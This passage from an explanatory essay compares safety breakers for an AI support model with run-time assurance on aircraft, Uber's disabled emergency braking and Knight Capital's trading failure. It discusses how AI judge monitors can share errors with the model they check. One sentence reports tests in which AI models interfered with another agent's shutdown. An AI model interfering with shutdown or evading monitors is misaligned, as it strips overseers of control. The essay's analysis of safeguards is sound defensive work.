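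People's errors also overlap less than those of AI models. On the dataset where Kohli's nine judges had 2.2 effective votes, human annotators had 5.8. However, the comparison favours people because those annotators' majority vote determined which answer counted as right.

| Check | Coverage | Cost | Independence from the support model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Every answer, but only for faults that somebody foresaw | Very little per answer; staff must update the rules | High, if the rule does not use the same faulty document |
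| Judge from another model family | New questions and faults, on as many answers as the shop pays for | About one extra model call per answer | Limited; it may miss about 64% of wrong answers |
| Human sample | New questions and faults, on a few answers | Minutes of staff time per answer | Probably higher, unless staff use the same faulty document |
| Combination | Rules on every answer, a judge on many, staff on a few | Mostly the judge's calls and about an hour of staff time a day | Best of the four, if their sources differ |

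The shop can lower the judge's cost by grading fewer answers, but the breaker then reacts more slowly. At 1,000 questions a day, collecting 500 graded answers takes half a day if the judge reads every answer and ten days if it reads one in twenty. A cheaper judge could read more answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two decision models, which score text more cheaply than a large language model. When one of them was confidently wrong, the large models nearly always made the same error, so paying for a large model to recheck the cheap judge's verdicts may add little protection.

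The checks can be combined, with each used for what it does best. A rule with a known answer can trip the breaker by itself. The judge can look for faults that nobody expected, and if it flags a high share of answers, that can trip the breaker or call a member of staff, depending on how good the fallback is. Staff should read some flagged answers to find out what is wrong, but the 22 answers they read each day should be a random sample of all answers. If they read only flagged answers, they will miss the mistakes that the judge shares with the support model.

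The random sample will take a long time to show how often the judge misses wrong answers, because a month of reading normally turns up only about seven. The shop can learn more by collecting 100 answers that staff know are wrong, including real ones from past faults, and counting how many the judge flags. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share. The shop should repeat the test whenever the provider updates either model.

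Ordinary code, rather than the judge model, should count the flags and operate the breaker. This is especially important because some AI models interfered with another agent's shutdown in controlled tests published in September 2026, according to Financial Express.

The same code can watch for a failure of the judge. If a fault makes the judge approve everything, the share of flagged answers drops to zero, and a breaker that reacts only to a high share would not trip. A working judge that normally flags 3.6% of answers has only about a one in 90 million chance of flagging none in 500, so a run of 500 answers without a flag should raise an alarm about the judge.

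## Aircraft that pass control from an AI pilot to a simple backup

An aircraft can hit the ground after one bad command, so its breaker has to act before anything has gone wrong, whereas a breaker that relies on an AI judge trips only after dozens of flagged answers, which customers have already read. Engineers call the aircraft method run-time assurance. An untrusted controller flies the aircraft while a simpler program keeps predicting whether a backup could still save it, and control switches to the backup before it is too late to recover.

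The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. Its untrusted controller may be a neural network, complicated software or a human pilot. A monitor (the health check) tracks the aircraft's state, and a switch determines whether the untrusted controller or the backup steers. In the standard version, engineers show in advance that the monitor, switch and backup meet their requirements.

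Simplex is attractive for AI because aviation rules are strict. A failure that would destroy a passenger aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can show that a neural network meets that standard by flying it. With Simplex, engineers verify only the simple parts and don't have to repeat that work when someone retrains the network. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller.

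### The switching condition

An aircraft can be undamaged and already beyond saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. The monitor therefore works with a smaller set of states, the recoverable ones. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as the states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. The rule is

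**leave the AI in control only if F(x, u) is in R**

Here *x* is the aircraft's current state, *u* is the AI's command, *F* predicts the state one step later and *R* is the set of recoverable states. If the predicted state is outside *R*, the backup takes over at once, while the aircraft is still inside *R*. If the prediction is accurate, the AI cannot fly the aircraft out of *R*, however bad its commands are.

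For an aircraft descending towards flat ground, the condition becomes a comparison of distances:

**switch when height ≤ v × t + v² / (2a) + m**

Here *v* is the closing speed, *t* is the reaction delay, *a* is the rate at which the pull-up slows the descent, and *m* is a buffer for errors. The first term is the height lost before the backup takes effect, and the second is the recovery distance. The table uses illustrative values of half a second for *t*, 100 feet per second every second for *a* (about three times the acceleration of gravity), and 200 feet for *m*.

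| Closing speed (feet per second) | Lost during the delay | Recovery distance | Buffer | Height at which control switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 ft | 200 ft | 200 ft | 500 ft |
| 500 | 250 ft | 1,250 ft | 200 ft | 1,700 ft |
| 1,000 | 500 ft | 5,000 ft | 200 ft | 5,700 ft |

Doubling the speed from 500 to 1,000 feet per second more than triples the height needed, so a fixed minimum altitude would be too high for slow descents or too low for fast ones.

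Real aircraft also roll, turn and fly over hills, which makes *R* hard to calculate. Engineers can map it in advance, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that simple fixed shapes, which take little computation to check, are conservative, so the backup takes over when it doesn't need to. The alternative is to simulate the backup's manoeuvre repeatedly during the flight, starting from the aircraft's current position. This copes better with changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less reliable as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

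The manoeuvre must also end in a safe state. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air the way a car can stop on the road, so its backup must finish with something the aircraft can keep doing, such as flying in a circle.

Simulating manoeuvres in flight can remove the need to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks on each manoeuvre the backup proposes. If the backup fails to produce a new safe manoeuvre, the aircraft can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

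The system also needs a rule for when to return control to the AI. If it does so as soon as the aircraft is back inside *R*, the two controllers may keep switching back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that this switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself, and recommends keeping the backup in control for a minimum time. Neither rule tests the AI, so a faulty one gets control back unless a person has to approve the return.

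### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known example in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and at the third call Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

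Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It projects the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now and compares it with a stored terrain map, plus a buffer. If the two meet, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground. The Air Force began using it on F-16s with digital flight controls in autumn 2014, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

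The system's design put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said during development that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off and lose its protection.

To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds from the results. If Auto GCAS acts when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late to pull up without touching the ground, it acts later than an alert pilot would have, so it does not interfere.

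This limit restricts the size of the buffer. In the example above, a 200-foot buffer at 500 feet per second lasts 0.4 seconds, and the designers could increase it to 750 feet before pilots found the system intrusive. At 100 feet per second, the buffer could be at most 150 feet. Low, shallow flying therefore leaves the least room for errors in the map. Pilots can choose between a normal mode and one for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

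Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or turn the system off. Interrupting a recovery is an unusual forced run because the person who may override the system is also the component it has found to be failing. The override does no harm when the pilot is unconscious, as in May 2016, because he cannot use it, but a disoriented pilot could cancel a recovery he needs. The designers accepted that risk, and the off switch helped win pilots' trust.

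### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that software can fly it. In early December 2022, AI agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew it, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which ran the programme. The agents flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

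In 2023 the AI flew dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports 21 flights before the dogfights began. The AI had learned by flying billions of simulated fights. The simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the developers added such rules before the live flights.

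Several safeguards could end the AI's control. The aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft exceeds one, they disengage the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand it to the safety pilot, The Air Current reports. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* also lists criteria for breaking off a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The F-16's ordinary safety systems backed up these safeguards. Calspan supplies the software that lets the X-62A imitate other aircraft, and its *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* describes the F-16 systems as the ultimate protection during tests.

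The safety trips are more like a circuit breaker with many fixed limits than like Auto GCAS, and they hand control to a person. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyzes a proposed test in which a neural network would fly in formation, with both run-time assurance and safety trips as safeguards. Run-time assurance prevents collisions. The safety trips can turn off both the network and its run-time assurance, which returns the aircraft to normal F-16 handling, so a faulty run-time assurance system would not stay in control.

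The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the programme's manager as saying that they never had to in the flights before the dogfights, and Kohler reports that they never used the switch during the dogfights. Neither statement covers the automatic trips, which could also have ended the AI's control.

The pilots might also have been too slow to intervene. Kohler puts the closest passes at 2,000 feet and 1,200 miles an hour. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft were about 1.1 seconds apart, and a pilot would have had little more than half a second to act before the aircraft broke the 1,000-foot limit. A person can take over from an AI that is drifting towards a boundary, but a head-on pass has to be protected by automatic limits and by planning the approach with a margin.

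The most detailed safety results from the X-62A come from flights without an AI. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter called Guardrails on five flights in September 2024, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails does not switch abruptly. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, and the backup's share is

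**λ = e^(−β × max(0, s))**

where *s* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and β sets how sharply the filter reacts. Far from a limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit it reaches one. The backup was a level 180-degree turn, which keeps the aircraft away from a forbidden area without changing its altitude.

Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of forbidden airspace. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the force on the aircraft sometimes exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. They had used a simplified model of how quickly the aircraft responds, and the real aircraft overshot. It also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed between the pilot and the backup. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that sells this kind of technology.

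AI agents flew the X-62A again in April 2026. Using live data from an infrared sensor, an agent made 27 interceptions over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. In a parallel programme, testers installed another company's agent and tried stricter safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* presents both programmes as successes but does not report how often the safety rules were triggered.

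### What the monitor and the backup share

Simplex protects an aircraft from faults in the untrusted controller, but much less from faults in anything the controllers share. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and backup run correctly in every control cycle. If the AI, monitor and backup all run on the same operating system, a crash of that system can disable all three at once.

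A delay can be as dangerous as a computer failure. In the example, the aircraft approaches the ground at 500 feet per second and control switches at 1,700 feet. If an overloaded computer takes one second to react instead of half a second, the aircraft needs 1,750 feet. It hits the ground even though the monitor makes the right decision and the backup performs the right manoeuvre.

An error in the terrain data has the same effect. Suppose a ridge is 300 feet higher than the map shows. When the monitor calculates a height of 1,700 feet, the true height is 1,400, but the recovery needs 1,500 even with no buffer. The aircraft would strike the ridge while still descending at about 140 feet per second. A buffer of 700 feet would cover both this error and the extra delay, and would still meet the 1.5-second limit. At lower closing speeds, a buffer that large would break the limit.

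Auto GCAS has protection against some of these faults. Its designers wanted to rule out, for example, a navigation failure that made it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. It therefore checks its supporting systems and does not act if one of them has failed, so it fails open and leaves the pilot without protection. This is sensible if the pilot is conscious, but the same fault would have left the student of May 2016 without a backup. Software can also check that a reading is within a reasonable range, but a map that showed a ridge 300 feet too low would pass that check.

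Replacing the human pilot with an AI could make the shared faults worse. A human pilot and the monitor fail for largely different reasons. On a clear day, she can see a mountain that is missing from the monitor's map, and the monitor can still use the map if she passes out. An AI pilot may use the same navigation system and terrain map as the monitor, so one wrong value could lead the AI towards the ridge and keep the monitor from detecting it. This would raise *b* in the formula from the first section, even though the safeguard hasn't changed. A radar altimeter or camera that only the monitor uses would lower *b* again.

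A mismatch between the aircraft and its mathematical model can also make the monitor and the backup fail together. The monitor uses the model to predict what the backup can do. If ice or damage makes the aircraft climb less well than the model assumes, the monitor switches too late and the backup also performs worse. Singletary and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the model, which leaves out wind. Their overshoots were small, and they suggest using a larger margin or a better model of the controls to address them.

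### Why the design transfers poorly to language models

Guardrails needs a model of how the system moves, a safety function that is positive when the system is safe, and a backup manoeuvre. For an altitude floor, the safety function is the aircraft's height minus the floor's height. Everyone agrees on what it means, and an instrument can measure it many times a second.

The shop's support model has nothing comparable. An engineer could treat the conversation's text as its state, but no agreed equation predicts what a customer will do after reading the next reply, and no agreed function is positive for safe conversations and negative for unsafe ones. An AI judge's score could stand in for that function, but it rates the reply and does not show whether the shop could still put things right.

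The shop's backup is also weaker than the aircraft's. Refusing to answer or calling in a member of staff prevents further bad advice, but doesn't undo advice that a customer has already followed. The last safe moment to switch depends on height and speed for the aircraft, but for the shop it depends on what the customer does next, which the shop can't measure.

The method works better for actions with a measurable limit. Suppose the shop lets its model pay refunds and wants to lose at most $10,000 a day. The model can pay up to $200 a minute, and the payment records lag three minutes behind, so up to $600 may be missing from the recorded total. If ordinary code hands refunds to staff when that total reaches $9,400, the shop stays within its limit. The calculation is the same as for the aircraft, with dollars in place of feet, and it holds however badly the model behaves. But it only limits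 the loss, so the model could still pay $9,300 to people who were owed nothing without triggering the switch.

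## Emergency braking that was switched off

Many cars have a safeguard similar to Auto GCAS called automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had factory-fitted emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

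### The last six seconds

Just before 10 pm the car was travelling at about 45 mph on a lit road, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, first with radar and then with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted movement |
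|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
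| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and could no longer detect that the object was crossing the road. It then treated the object as stationary or predicted that it would move as objects of its type usually do, which for a vehicle or bicycle meant following the lane. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

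At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so and registered an emergency. The car was slowing slightly, but only for a planned right turn.

### A delay to prevent false braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 0.71 g, or braking that built up faster than about 0.5 g per second. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression." During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert her when the second began.

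Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, and other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false braking, but they show that following traffic was a hazard.

At the recorded speeds, the car covered about 61 of the remaining 73 feet during that second. The software then checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed; otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. It therefore braked less hard in the most serious emergencies. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

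Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. Braking that builds up at 0.5 g per second takes 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the impact at about 35 mph if the software had started braking at once, and at about 23 mph if braking could also have built up at 2 g per second, the limit Uber adopted later.

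The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only soften a crash, which left fewer layers of protection.

### The safeguard Uber had removed

Volvo's City Safety system could warn the driver of a pedestrian or cyclist ahead and brake if the driver neither braked nor steered away. It worked whenever a person drove the car but was off whenever Uber's experimental software did, which Volvo had made possible.

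Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons for disabling Volvo's emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. Uber delayed its own system's emergency response for a separate reason, to avoid false braking.

Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety turned on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. Without any response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

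These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the NTSB says the pedestrian function worked. Slowing to below 10 mph would mean losing more than 33 mph, but the stated maximum reduction was 28 mph for pedestrians and 30 mph for cyclists. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

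Volvo's City Safety was valuable because it detected hazards independently of Uber's system. Uber's emergency response relied on the same classifications and predictions as its ordinary driving, so the error that kept the car from slowing also delayed the emergency response. City Safety used its own radar and camera, so that error would not have affected it. However, Uber switched it off because the two systems shared radio frequencies and the brakes.

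### The operator as the last safeguard

With City Safety off, Uber relied on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up again about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

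It also blamed Uber's poor oversight. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, partly because a new tablet made it easier to record events. Cameras filmed the operators, and although supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

People pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails, an effect known as automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and each uneventful trip gave her less reason to watch the road. Although she did not share the software's errors, she was not a fully independent safeguard, because her reliability depended partly on how well the software had performed before.

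### Removing a safeguard without permission

By disabling City Safety, Uber in effect overrode emergency braking across its whole fleet before any alarm had sounded. It did not need approval from anyone outside the companies. US standards did not require automatic emergency braking in 2018, so disabling it broke none of them. Arizona did not require an application to test automated cars with a person inside. Uber's test division had no safety department and no manager working solely on safety.

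Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. By then it had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so City Safety could stay on while Uber's software drove. It took about nine months to resolve the technical conflict that had justified disabling City Safety.

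Uber also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It removed the one-second delay in stages and let the system brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, although testing at 25 mph is weak evidence of how often they would occur at 45 mph.

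A second operator returned to the car. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

The NTSB also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle standards, require every developer testing on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate each assessment. More than six years later, in June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposal for a voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

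### The US rule on emergency braking

In 2024 NHTSA made automatic emergency braking compulsory for new cars and light trucks. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). According to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*, the system must work from 6.2 to 90 mph when a car is about to hit another vehicle, and up to 45.3 mph when it is about to hit a pedestrian. In tests, the system must keep the car from hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph.

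Manufacturers may not install a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off at speeds where it must work. Police vehicles are exempt because officers may need to block or push another car. A control with another purpose is allowed to turn the system off as a side effect. For example, a towing mode may do so if the manufacturer has determined that automatic braking is unsafe with a trailer. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, businesses that modify or repair cars must not make them noncompliant. It is less clear whether the standard would stop a developer from altering its own test fleet, as Uber did.

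Carmakers' main objection is that the rule will cause unwanted braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Statement on NHTSA's rejection of automatic emergency braking petition* predicts that driving in the US will become "unpredictable, erratic". To address false braking, NHTSA included two tests in the rule, in which the car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars. The system must add less than 0.25 g of braking in each test. When NHTSA proposed the tests, it described them as only a baseline that could not cover every cause of false braking, and it expected manufacturers to deal with the rest.

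In November 2024 NHTSA granted parts of the carmakers' petitions for changes but left the rule largely as it was, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The Alliance went to court in January 2025. The case was put on hold the next month and was still pending in late November 2026.

The original deadlines are also still in force, so large manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029 and small ones a year later. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The delay takes effect only if NHTSA adopts a final rule, although some trade articles, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, reported it as already complete. NHTSA argues that the technology has progressed more slowly than it expected. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*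 (2026) reports that NHTSA found problems at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models, and that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA has also invited evidence on the dangers of unexpected braking.

### Why drivers may object to correct braking

Some braking that seems false to a driver is a correct response to a real hazard. Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at speed *v*, can brake at a rate *a*, and could instead steer around it by moving sideways a distance *d* at a sideways acceleration *s*. The last moments to brake and to steer, measured in seconds before impact, are

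**last moment to brake = v / (2a)**

**last moment to steer = √(2d / s)**

The time needed to avoid a crash by braking grows with speed, but the time needed to avoid it by steering does not. If the car brakes at 0.9 g, and steering clear means moving 6.5 feet sideways at 0.5 g, the driver can wait until about 0.9 seconds before impact to steer at any speed. At 25 mph, the system can wait until 0.6 seconds before impact to brake, when it is too late to steer clear. At 62 mph, it must brake 1.6 seconds before impact, while the driver still has 0.7 seconds to start steering. The two times are equal at about 36 mph.

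Above that speed, a system that must prevent every collision will sometimes brake when the driver was about to change lanes safely. Auto GCAS avoids a similar problem by acting later than an alert pilot would. A carmaker could also have its system brake later and accept some crashes at lower speeds, but FMVSS 127 requires cars to avoid every collision in its tests.

Automatic emergency braking sometimes activates when there is no obstacle. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have told US regulators about systems that braked for an overpass's shadow or for a guardrail on a bend. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023 after 18 complaints of such braking, and some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy trucks, but these cases show that a false activation can stop a vehicle on a fast road.

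### Momentary override and lasting deactivation

The best argument for forbidding an off switch is that a driver who uses it doesn't know when an emergency will come. She may turn the system off after a false alarm on Monday and be distracted when a child runs into the road on Friday. Pedestrians also bear much of the risk without a say in the decision. A ban also gives manufacturers a reason to fix false braking, because drivers annoyed by it can't switch the system off. NHTSA has estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, though the ban on switches accounts for only part of those figures.

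One argument against banning an off switch is that a faulty system may brake for nothing again and again, and the driver is the person best placed to notice. FMVSS 127 requires the car to warn of a malfunction, but a system that mistakes shadows for obstacles may not register one. Without a switch, the owner has to keep driving the car until a workshop can repair it, even though it may stop in traffic. The pressure on manufacturers helps only if they can fix the problem, and NHTSA's own case for a delay casts some doubt on whether they can.

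Much of this disagreement is about lasting deactivation, where the system stays off until somebody turns it back on. In a momentary override, the driver steers away or presses the accelerator during the event, and the system is ready again for the next one. This deals with a single false alarm with little effect on later safety. The driver also has to act at the time, which is some evidence that she is paying attention. A distracted driver like the operator in Tempe would not override the braking, because she would not know there was anything to override.

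With momentary override, a driver who panics and presses the accelerator instead of the brake sends the car the same signal as one who has seen that the road is clear. Steering is probably better evidence of intent, although a frightened driver may also swerve. Momentary override also doesn't help much when a faulty system brakes several times on one trip, since the driver has to react correctly each time.

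The case for banning lasting deactivation is therefore strong if the system works properly but weak if it keeps braking falsely. One compromise would be a switch that records each use and turns automatic braking back on whenever the car starts. The driver could finish a trip safely without accidentally leaving the system off for the next one, and the manufacturer could use the records to identify models that brake falsely. Pedestrians would still lose the system's protection for the rest of that trip.

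In a car without a driver, nobody is in a position to judge whether to override the brakes. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed letting manufacturers of fully autonomous cars leave out the brake pedal. One reason, according to Mondaq, is that a passenger might press the pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the driving system. Under the proposal, onboard systems would have to control the brakes, and manufacturers could not rely solely on braking commands sent from outside the car.

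## Trading halts and kill switches in financial markets

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital's order router malfunctioned. The firm had no automatic way to stop it, and staff took about 45 minutes to do so. Knight lost more than $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

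### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, split each customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges.

The servers still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which left it unable to stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete.

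In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (an on-off marker in each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

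From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so there was time to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent child orders continuously. From 212 parent orders, it produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

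Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. The rollback did harm because the old version was the dangerous one, though withdrawing the latest change is usually a sensible first step and ended most of Anthropic's faults in 2025.

Knight already had the measurement a breaker would have needed. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions eventually reached more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed it in less than a second.

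Senior staff saw the account growing soon after the opening. Their monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits, raised no alarms, and lagged when trading was heavy. The flood of orders therefore also made the tool for monitoring it inaccurate, which is a common-cause failure. Because the account mixed trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. They also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

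Knight could build automatic stops, since one of its trading groups had them to halt certain strategies that lost too much money. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether its other systems could fail in a similar way.

### Direct and exclusive control

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013). The rule requires brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange to check each order before sending it, and to block any order that looks erroneous or would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit.

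The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, explains why it was needed. Some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name without sending orders through its systems, and trusted the customers to have their own controls. The SEC gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

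The rule requires a broker to keep its controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The broker may buy the software from another company and run it on that company's premises, but only the broker may decide to change the settings. A customer may add stricter limits of its own. However, the broker's controls may not come from the customer, its affiliates or a company with close business ties to it, because customers would then in effect "police themselves".

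Some firms objected that a customer's technology could be just as good, and one warned that the delay from independent checks could destroy certain businesses. The SEC accepted that some customers had effective tools but kept the requirement, with one exception. A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final customer better, though the first broker remains responsible.

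This is independence in a legal sense, and it keeps the party that wants to trade from loosening its own trading limit. It protects much less against a technical fault, as in Knight's case, because Knight was the broker and nobody else controlled its systems. Several of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, its order router, but the faulty orders originated inside SMARS. Comparing the child orders leaving the router with their parent orders would have caught them.

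In the shop whose support model pays refunds, a limit in the model's instructions, or in a filter that runs before the model, can fail as Knight's controls did. The limit has to sit between the model and the payment system, and the shop has to set it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that still make the mistake of letting a trading venue set their financial limits.

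### The EU's kill function

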